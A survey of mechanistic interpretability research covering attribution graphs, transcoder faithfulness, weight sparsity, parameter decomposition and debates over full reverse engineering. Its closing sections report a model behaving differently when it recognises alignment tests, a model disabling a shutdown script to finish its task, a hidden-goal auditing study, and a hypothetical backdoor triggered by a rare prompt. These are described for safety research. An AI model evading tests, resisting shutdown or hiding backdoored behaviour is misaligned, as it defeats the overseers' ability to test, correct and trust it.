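| Error node | fixed | fixed | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 0.9 |

If the threshold is 0.5, the target outputs 0.9. Without the first feature, the total would be −0.3 and the target would output zero.

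Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues took the absolute value of every edge and rescaled each node's inputs so that they added up to one. If A is the resulting table, the influence of each node on each other node along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

If an output token gets 0.7 of its input from one feature, and that feature gets 0.5 of its input from an earlier one, the earlier feature's influence along this path is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The default pruning settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges 500-fold.

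Hundreds of nodes may remain, so the researchers grouped similar features by hand into "supernodes". In a prompt about the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for completing the acronym, so the researchers merged the three into one supernode. Grouping is subjective, and they did not measure how much of a model's behaviour the final, simplified diagrams explain.

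### Testing a graph on the original model

The graph describes the replacement model, so the group tested its predictions on the original model. They changed a feature's activation, often to a negative multiple of its usual value, and added the resulting change to the MLP outputs over a range of layers. They then recomputed the later layers with the attention patterns frozen.

Part of this test is bound to succeed because, with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from the same weights the researchers used to draw the edge. The test is informative about indirect effects. If A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A should also weaken C and change the output. The researchers usually altered several features at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, so a successful test confirms the broad outline of a mechanism more than its details.

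They also checked 20 prompts more systematically by ablating every feature in each graph. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. In a separate comparison, the original model and the corrected replacement responded similarly one layer after a disturbance, but their responses diverged substantially over further layers. This makes long chains in a graph less reliable than single steps.

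### Recalling a capital, planning a rhyme and adding two numbers

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study several behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could do this by recalling a memorised link between the two cities or by first identifying the state. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so both routes were present.

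Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because the replacement produced a specific new answer instead of just damaging the old one.

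The second case was a rhyming couplet. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to write a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the second line end with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time.

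The planned word also affected earlier words in the line. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", and suppressing them changed that word to suit the new ending. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

In the third case, the model added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit. The second group included "lookup table" features, such as one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. These activated features for sums that end in 5, and the two groups' results combined to give 95.

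The lookup features are necessary because a single feature cannot detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's value is the sum of one contribution from each number. Its values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both exceed the threshold, at least one of the other two must as well, so a feature meant to detect sums of 5 would also fire for sums of 4 or 6.

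Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, as though the model had added 9 to 9 while keeping the right tens digit. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts. The interventions are therefore better evidence for two separate routes than for an exact account of the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, which isn't what the graph shows.

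The 6-and-9 feature was also active outside arithmetic. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number, it helped the model predict the year 1995. Replacing the feature with one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

Addition features are unusually easy to label accurately, because researchers can test each one on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Before running these tests, Ameisen and colleagues judged the features from examples of text and made numerous mistakes. For instance, they thought the 6-and-9 feature detected any sum ending in 5. Labels for harder topics, such as refusals, are probably less accurate than the tested labels for addition.

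Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from the successes, and they say that even these graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The failures have several causes. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Graphs also omit inactive features, even though their inactivity can matter. For example, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and the model answers a question about a familiar name only when other features suppress them.

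### Explaining where a head attends

Freezing attention also hides why the model attends to a particular word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original attribution graph connected "Sally" in the first sentence directly to "Sally" in the output, so it omitted the part of induction that Elhage and colleagues had explained in 2021.

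Kamath and colleagues filled part of this gap by splitting attention scores into pairs of features. If the residual stream at the query position is approximately a sum of features u_i with activations a_i, and at the key position a sum of features v_j with activations b_j, then

score ≈ Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W_QK v_j).

Suppose a query feature has activation 2, a key feature has activation 3, and the head's QK circuit connects them with a weight of 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 such pairs, so researchers inspect those with the largest contributions. The score also includes terms for biases and reconstruction errors.

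Researchers also need to know which attention heads carry a given connection, but there are too many routes between distant layers to check. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer and they can divide it among that layer's heads. However, connections through the MLPs are then no longer linear, and keeping them linear was the reason for using transcoders.

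On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of these heads made the model suggest other typical names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". This required changing between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads. Fewer than half as many were needed when the attention of the remaining heads was held fixed, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

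The method also revealed a mechanism the researchers had not expected. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and another set did so if they did not. The model did not seem to recall the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish correct from incorrect sums.

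Other cases remain partly unexplained. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, heads attended to option B because features for "correct answer" were active there, but error nodes hid most of how the model had computed those features. The method also explains attention scores, not the final attention shares, which depend on how each position's score compares with the others. Explaining why a head attended to one word may therefore require knowing why it did not attend to the others, which researchers still have to look for by hand.

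*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead looks for the subspaces in which a head's queries and keys encode particular kinds of information. It also measures how much of each attention score these subspaces leave unexplained.

A head may do something different on one prompt than it does on most text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built *HeadVis*, an interactive tool that combines QK attributions with examples of a head's attention across a large dataset. One head, which earlier work had studied for its role in measuring line width, also connected the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776. Its attention to years was strong only from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the examples nor the attributions had shown. The head behind the multiple-choice answers, by contrast, seemed to have one broader function, finding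 and copying whatever content the context had marked as relevant. The researchers are not fully convinced of this because they have no description precise enough to test. They released the tool's interface as open source, with a demonstration on Gemma 3 1B.

### Open tools and independent results

Researchers outside Anthropic can build attribution graphs with circuit-tracer, an open-source library that works on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Training the transcoders takes the most computation. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) used eight H100 processors for 17 hours to train a cross-layer transcoder for the 1-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-1B. The transcoder has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. The software still holds attention patterns fixed.

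Published applications of cross-layer transcoders are few. Draye and colleagues cite a 2025 replication by Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire, who applied the method to GPT-2's date-range task. That task has a known circuit, and Conmy and colleagues had used it to test ACDC.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the manual steps of grouping and labelling nodes. It measures how much each input word contributes to a node and how much the node contributes to each candidate output. It then groups nodes with similar contribution profiles and uses a language model to describe each group. A second model predicts the profiles from the description.

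On questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, the system recovered groups of neurons for steps such as "Texas" and "say Austin". Its descriptions predicted the groups' inputs about as well as human labels did (average correlation 0.77 against 0.78) and their outputs better (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison favours the system somewhat, because it generates several descriptions and keeps the best-scoring one. The study also shows that the two-step route through the state is not peculiar to Claude or to transcoders, since it found the route in Llama using ordinary MLP neurons as nodes.

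Planning has proved less general. Hanna and Ameisen studied it in Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They define planning as having a feature for a future word that causes the model both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to produce a context that suits it (backward planning).

A simple test is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the word after the article is "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably predicted "an" where it was correct, doing so in over 80 per cent of cases. The two smallest models always predicted "a". In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and activated other features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made "an" less likely where it was correct, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely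 where the model had failed to predict it.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly or through intermediate features. When they changed the planning features while freezing all the others, the effects became much weaker, so the intermediate features matter. Strengthening the planning features also helped the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that these models have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

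Qwen-3 gave a different result from Claude on couplets. The largest Qwen-3 model completed about 60 per cent of couplets with a full rhyme. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models use the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which shows forward planning. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the altered line and from the original one, then steered the model towards the new rhyme after each. The model found the rhyme equally often in both cases, so the altered line had not prepared for it any better than the original. Near the end of the second line, the model attended to the first line to get the sound it needed. This is close to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected from Claude.

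The difference may come from the models' size or training, and a study of one model family can't separate the two. Within Qwen-3, both kinds of planning increased with size, and forward planning developed first.

### Whether the replacement uses the same mechanism

A more basic problem is that any graph built from transcoders can misrepresent how the model computes, because a transcoder can predict an MLP's output correctly by a different method, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same list. The transcoder then gives a false explanation of the MLP, whereas an autoencoder that describes activations in an odd way makes them harder to understand. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) writes that he underappreciated this difference when researchers switched from autoencoders to transcoders.

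His example is a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i).

A transcoder trained on varied data learned these two features for each input. When Olah made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5 per cent of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises p and outputs p. This saves activations, because one feature activates instead of three, but the original network has no such feature.

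With invented weights, the extra feature might compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and add the result to each of the first three outputs. At p, the transcoder correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If the first input falls to 0.5, the feature outputs 0.5 and the transcoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), assuming no other feature is active, while the original gives (0.5, 1, 1). A graph drawn at p would show all three inputs causing each output, although each output in the original depends on only one input.

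Olah's proposed remedy compares how the two respond to small changes. The Jacobian J is a table of how fast each output changes with each input. Training can penalise the difference

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖².

At p, the first three rows and columns of the original's Jacobian form an identity matrix, while the invented feature fills the same block with ones. The squared difference between the Jacobians is 6, even though the two outputs are identical. Adding this difference as a penalty removed the memorised feature almost completely. Olah calls the work very preliminary and expects complications in real models. If a model stores features in superposition, its Jacobian contains traces of the overlap, which a good explanation should leave out.

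*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, from February 2026, argues that training also encourages cross-layer transcoders to depart from the original model, because they can replace a chain of steps with several direct connections. Its example is a small hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The network's first layer computes the two XORs and its second layer combines them, so cutting the link between the layers breaks the computation. The cross-layer transcoder gave the right output on all 16 inputs without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output.

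The sparsity penalty is smaller when an active early feature writes to later layers than when new features activate there. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues used, a feature's penalty depends on the length of its concatenated output vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length √4 = 2. If four separate features each write one of those vectors, their lengths add up to 4.

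Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible case of this. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder did not show this. Its simpler graph is easier to read and less likely to break when the transcoder misses one link in a long chain, but it may omit steps that the model takes.

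The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different conclusions. Researchers examined how Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT software licence with "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Separate transcoders for each layer revealed a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing it made the model write "selling" instead. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to this feature, and its graph suggested that the model had memorised the text. Nobody knows the true circuit, but the effect of suppressing the verb feature favours the account from the per-layer transcoders.

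Some readers of this work replied that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. That standard is fair for forecasting behaviour, but it is too weak for finding out whether a model calculated an answer or recalled it, because the two differ in the steps the circuit skips.

The interventions on Claude give some evidence that the steps in a graph also occur in the model itself. Replacing the Texas features with California ones would not have produced "Sacramento" if the intermediate step existed only in the replacement model. But such tests can't detect steps that a graph omits. Comparing the graphs from both kinds of transcoder could reveal some of these omissions. Other proposals are to penalize features separately for each layer they write to, or to let them write only to nearby layers. In an informal trial on a Qwen 3 model, separate penalties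 made little difference to how active features were spread across layers.

Arora and colleagues used a more radical remedy, tracing circuits between the model's own neurons, which removes the need to train a substitute. Their method still treats the non-linear functions as fixed multipliers on each prompt and doesn't trace effects through queries and keys, so it shares the problems of freezing. The resulting circuits may also be less clear. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder gave more interpretable units and more complete graphs than neurons did, even after they had discarded the neurons' weak activations.

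## Reading circuits from the weights of language models

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. The *Distill* group read its circuits from weights, which are the same for every input, so its account of a curve detector applied to any photograph. Learned features seem to make it possible to read circuits from the weights of language models too. Researchers can calculate the virtual weight between any two features from the directions they write and read, and then look for circuits in the full table of weights. But many of these weights have no function. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding them was their group's main reason for studying attribution graphs.

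### Weights that come from overlap

Suppose that an early feature for French text writes (1, 0) to a two-dimensional stream, and another for Java code writes (0.6, 0.8). The directions overlap because the stream also has to carry other features. A later feature predicts French word endings and reads the stream along (1, 0). Its virtual weights are

French: 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

Java: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6.

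The second weight is more than half as large as the first, although Java code is unrelated to French endings. If the later feature has a threshold of 0.7, Java code alone never activates it, so the model's performance doesn't suffer. The 0.6 is an interference weight, a virtual weight that arises from overlap and is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. An attribution graph for a French sentence leaves out this edge because the Java feature is inactive, but a table meant to cover every input still includes the 0.6.

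Olah and colleagues demonstrated this with the toy model of superposition, in which each feature should connect only to itself. They trained two copies from different random seeds, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version, where features also had to connect to other features, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not separate them.

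A more principled test is to remove each weight and see whether the loss rises. This is impractical in a large model. The biggest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which gives about 900 trillion possible feature pairs.

### Scoring the weights of a one-layer model

Turner and colleagues applied this test to a transformer small enough for it, with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, plus an error term, and wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits. This produced about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the model's parameter count.

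For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The researchers gave weights two scores to identify such cases.

Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w from a source with activation s to the logit of a token with probability p, it is

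effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p).

Suppose s is 1. On those tokens, a weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.5 scores ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. A weight of 4 to a token with probability 0.0001 scores only 0.0008, because other paths have already made that token very unlikely.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful because it can only take probability away from the correct token. Its effectiveness was around a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". "E" ranked second by effectiveness, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

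A weight's size was sometimes a good guide to whether it was helpful. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text favoured tokens that begin Chinese characters, but those from a feature for the ends of French and other European words favoured Arabic script. Effectiveness was a more reliable guide. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, though helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range.

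The researchers then removed weights, starting with the least effective:

| Virtual weights kept | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.01 |
| 15% | 0.07 |

Keeping 1 per cent of the weights, roughly the size of the original model, badly damaged its predictions. Even the 15 per cent version has about 50 million weights for a single layer, so it is far from a readable program.

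Better scores probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48 per cent were helpful on average, but about 2.4 per cent of the weights supplied 90 per cent of the total helpfulness. Turner and colleagues don't know how a model with only those weights would perform, because scoring all the weights this way would take too much computation and the effect of removing many at once may differ from the sum of the effects of removing each one.

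They suspect the units are the problem. For instance, a model might use general rules about languages or parts of speech, which look like thousands of separate weights when written token by token. Their transcoder also had several polysemantic features. The loss was still falling when training ended, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights.

### What a feature connects to

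Virtual weights can still be useful without a complete filter for interference weights. In May 2026, Anthropic reported testing whether virtual weights help predict which features steer a model's behaviour. The researchers weighted each connection by how often and how strongly its two features are active together, which ranks many interference weights lower.

Two features looked almost identical by the usual descriptions, since both responded to the word "green" in code and promoted tokens related to green. Both were also active when the model was asked for the colour of grass, but suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. Their strongest downstream connections explained the difference. The first feature's led to features for naming colours, and the second's led to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the prompt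 asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and asked it to rank them by how likely they were to steer the answer. A perfect score is 0, and guessing gives 0.5 on average. Given only the texts that activate each feature, the model scored 0.457. Adding the tokens that each feature directly promotes improved this to 0.446, while adding downstream features instead improved it to 0.381. With all three, the score was 0.355. This is a modest gain on a very small test, but it suggests that a feature's label should describe what the feature does as well as what activates it.

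### Training a model with few connections

Another approach is to train a model with few nonzero weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries (in magnitude) of every weight matrix to zero. For example, keeping half of the row (0.9, −0.2, 0.05, −1.1) leaves (0.9, 0, 0, −1.1). They reduced the share they kept during training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

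The group tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with ordinary weights) that predicted code equally well.

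One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron fires at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The final token therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

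The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, 9 of which belong to this circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could have found the circuit without first choosing the task. A description of the model that covers every input requires finding circuits this way.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text and compares the average with a threshold. With invented numbers, two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates nested lists from flat ones. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is below the threshold. The group predicted that the model would therefore close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and it did. This is better evidence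 for the explanation than the circuit's size, because the prediction was about the complete model on inputs outside the original task. Similarly capable dense models made the same error.

The bracket circuit is less self-contained. Its components have about 1,500 connections to the rest of the model, including to some parts that the simple account leaves out. The researchers doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task.

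The main drawback is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as a dense model of similar ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser also worsens its predictions. Widening it while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improves its predictions and legibility, but the group could not preserve legibility beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge in November 2026. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used a larger model, with about 416 million parameters, to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. But at least 10 per cent of its weights were non-zero, so it was much less sparse than the models with the quotation-mark and bracket circuits.

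Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to match the best dense ones, so they also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type of quotation mark. A similar experiment on colons had a weaker effect, and they call this work preliminary.

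### Whether sparse circuits describe the model

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and found smaller circuits than in dense models on two of three tasks, and a weaker result on the third. He then showed that the pruning method can build a circuit the model doesn't use. He invented a nonsense task in which the correct output was "is" after a sentence about a male name and "when" after one about a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95 per cent accurate. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

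Some nodes also changed their role after pruning. In another test, Drori used prompts with two names of opposite genders, where the right pronoun matched the first name. Picking the pronoun that does not match the second name also works on these prompts, but fails when both names have the same gender. Many of the pruned circuits used this wrong rule and gave the right answer a probability of almost zero on same-gender prompts, while the full model gave it an average of 81 per cent.

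Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training. He also replaced removed activations with zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages. He thinks averages might have given more faithful but much larger circuits. Gao and colleagues confirmed the bracket result in the unpruned model, so the objection doesn't overturn it. But the objection does mean that a small, readable circuit needs this kind of confirmation.

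Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights rather than task circuits. They removed one weight at a time, and a language model wrote a short rule for where the removal mattered. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25 per cent. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that rise to 0.002, the rule accounts for 80 per cent of the effect.

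On new text, 15 per cent of the non-zero weights in one of the OpenAI models reliably passed, as did 9.6 per cent in one of Drori's. In two dense models, only 1.5 and 0.4 per cent did. Sparse training therefore makes single weights easier to interpret across ordinary text, but most of the non-zero weights still have no short description of this kind.

### Splitting the weights into simple parts

Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained model and looks for new units within its weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It writes all the model's weights as a sum of components with three properties:

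- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights. This is stricter than reproducing the model's behaviour, which different weights could also do.
- Minimality: the model needs as few components as possible on any one input.
- Simplicity: each component involves few layers and few directions.

For example, the toy model that stores two features in one dimension has weights W = (1, −1), which split into (1, 0) + (0, −1). When only the first feature is present, removing the second component leaves the stored number at 1. Standard matrix factorisation could find only one component, because the matrix has only one row.

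The method recovered the features in toy models with 5 features in 2 dimensions and 40 in 10, though the components were 6 to 11 per cent too small. It also separated the 100 simple functions that a network computed with 50 neurons, even when the neurons were spread over two layers, although some components partly represented a second function. But each component took up as much memory as the whole model, and the researchers had to choose in advance how many components would be active.

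Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these components with rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction within a single weight matrix. A small network estimates the importance g of each piece on each input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential piece (g = 1) stays intact, while an unimportant one (g = 0) can be scaled down by any amount. The objective has three main parts:

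loss = error in the summed weights + change in output under random scaling + penalty on importance.

Random scaling guards against overlooking pieces whose effects cancel out, a problem that also affects pruning. If one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged. A method that removes everything at once could therefore wrongly classify both as unimportant, even though removing either one alone would change the logit by 3.

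The stochastic version recovered the toy features almost exactly, with sizes within about 3 per cent. It found one large mechanism in the output weights of the 50-neuron network, where the earlier method had found 100 small ones. The researchers now think the earlier answer was wrong. They had been unsure which answer to expect, so this result is weaker evidence than the recovery of known features.

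### Parameter decomposition in a language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In addition to scaling unimportant pieces randomly, they searched for the scaling that would do the most damage and trained the decomposition to withstand it. They also penalised pieces that were needed too often, which discourages a single piece from serving several functions.

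The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces and needed an average of 205 at each token position. Giving it up to four times as much capacity hardly changed the number of pieces in use, whereas larger transcoders kept splitting their features. This stability is an advantage for anyone who wants a single list of the model's parts.

It also divided up attention in a new way, with one query piece and one key piece together making several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the interaction between these two pieces largely eliminated this attention in all of those heads, so the previous-token mechanism in this model isn't confined to the head a researcher would normally label as the previous-token head. As a further test, the group edited one piece by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons.

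The decomposition does not yet fully explain the model. Keeping only the pieces with non-zero importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. A longer search for damaging combinations also broke the decomposition, so pieces labelled unimportant can matter together. The researchers don't think a decomposition should resist such searches completely, because a search can exploit random noise, but they have no rule for how much resistance is enough. They also still used attribution graphs to trace circuits for selected behaviours, and acknowledge that these graphs leave the non-linear steps unexplained.

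Olah and colleagues question the assumption that weights are a sum of separate mechanisms. Suppose a network has to double two features stored in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding a separate weight of 2 for each would give 4. One could call the shared weight a single mechanism, but this is less natural when features share a weight only partly.

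### Comparing the three approaches

| Approach | Main assumption | Main result | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter virtual weights | The learned features are suitable units | 85% of weights can go at a cost of 0.07 nats | One layer, 2.9 million parameters |
| Train with sparse weights | Findings carry over to ordinary models | Some complete circuits with about ten connections | Tens of millions of non-zero weights with legible circuits |
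| Decompose parameters | Weights are a sum of simple parts, few of which matter at once | About 10,000 parts, 205 needed per position | Four layers, 67 million parameters |

Sparse training has produced the clearest circuits, but only in models built for the purpose. Parameter decomposition has made the most progress in explaining existing models, because it has divided both the attention and MLP weights of a complete small language model into parts that apply to every input. But Turner and colleagues point out that these parts also communicate through the residual stream, so multiplying their weights together will still produce interference.

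## Whether full reverse engineering is worth pursuing

Parameter decomposition and sparse training have worked only on models far smaller than the ones people use. By December 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had stopped treating full reverse engineering as their main goal. Some critics think this gives up too much, while others think the goal was never realistic.

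### The case for complete understanding

Elhage and colleagues argued for reverse engineering on safety grounds in 2021. People keep discovering new abilities and harmful behaviours in large models, sometimes years after training. If researchers could read a model like source code, they might explain the known problems systematically, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built.

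Behavioural tests find only the problems they happen to trigger. Suppose a coding model inserts a security flaw only when a certain company's name and a certain date appear together, which happens in one prompt in a billion. A million random prompts would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the flaw. But the circuit that detects the combination is always in the weights, so someone with a full account of the weights could find it without guessing the trigger.

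This argument depends on the account being complete. *Toy Models of Superposition* argued that a complete list of features would be a step towards showing that a certain kind of circuit, such as one for deception, does not exist. A partial list can only show that a circuit exists. Current lists are far from complete. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary lacks features for some London boroughs.

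In his 2023 essay *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah presented features and circuits as a foundation for finding larger structures once researchers had solved superposition. He thought these structures might make whole models manageable. If all else failed, he thought AI could automate the work, though he preferred a more elegant solution.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argued in an April 2025 essay that opacity is an obstacle where the law requires someone to explain a decision, and that it keeps biologists from learning much from models that predict DNA and protein sequences well. These are good reasons for interpretability but weaker ones for full reverse engineering, because a bank that has to explain why it refused a loan needs to account for only that decision.

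### Google DeepMind's change of course

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team aims to help artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, go well. They judged that interpretability had already produced useful safety applications from highly incomplete understanding, while near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach. They did not rule it out or say that everyone should stop trying.

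Their main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When researchers found a direction associated with this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They did not need to know how the model recognised the tests, and sparse autoencoders did not beat the simpler steering method. The result showed that the original score of zero was misleading, but the 8 per cent is not a precise measurement of the model's normal behaviour, because the subtraction only partly solved the problem of test awareness and may have had other effects.

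The team now recommends that each project have a "North Star" (its real goal) and a proxy task (an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards that goal). A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researchers believe they were closer to the real goal. By this standard, the team thinks it wasted much of its work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. It had measured how well they reconstructed activations for a given number of active features, but could not say how much a somewhat lower error mattered. The team learned much more from practical tests, many of which had disappointing results.

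A proxy task can measure understanding directly. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, one group trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers tried to discover it. The task can also be a prediction that might turn out wrong, such as Gao and colleagues' prediction that their sparse model would close long nested lists incorrectly. That prediction would also need some link to a safety goal.

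Nanda and colleagues also advise researchers to try the simplest methods first. They investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining its activations.

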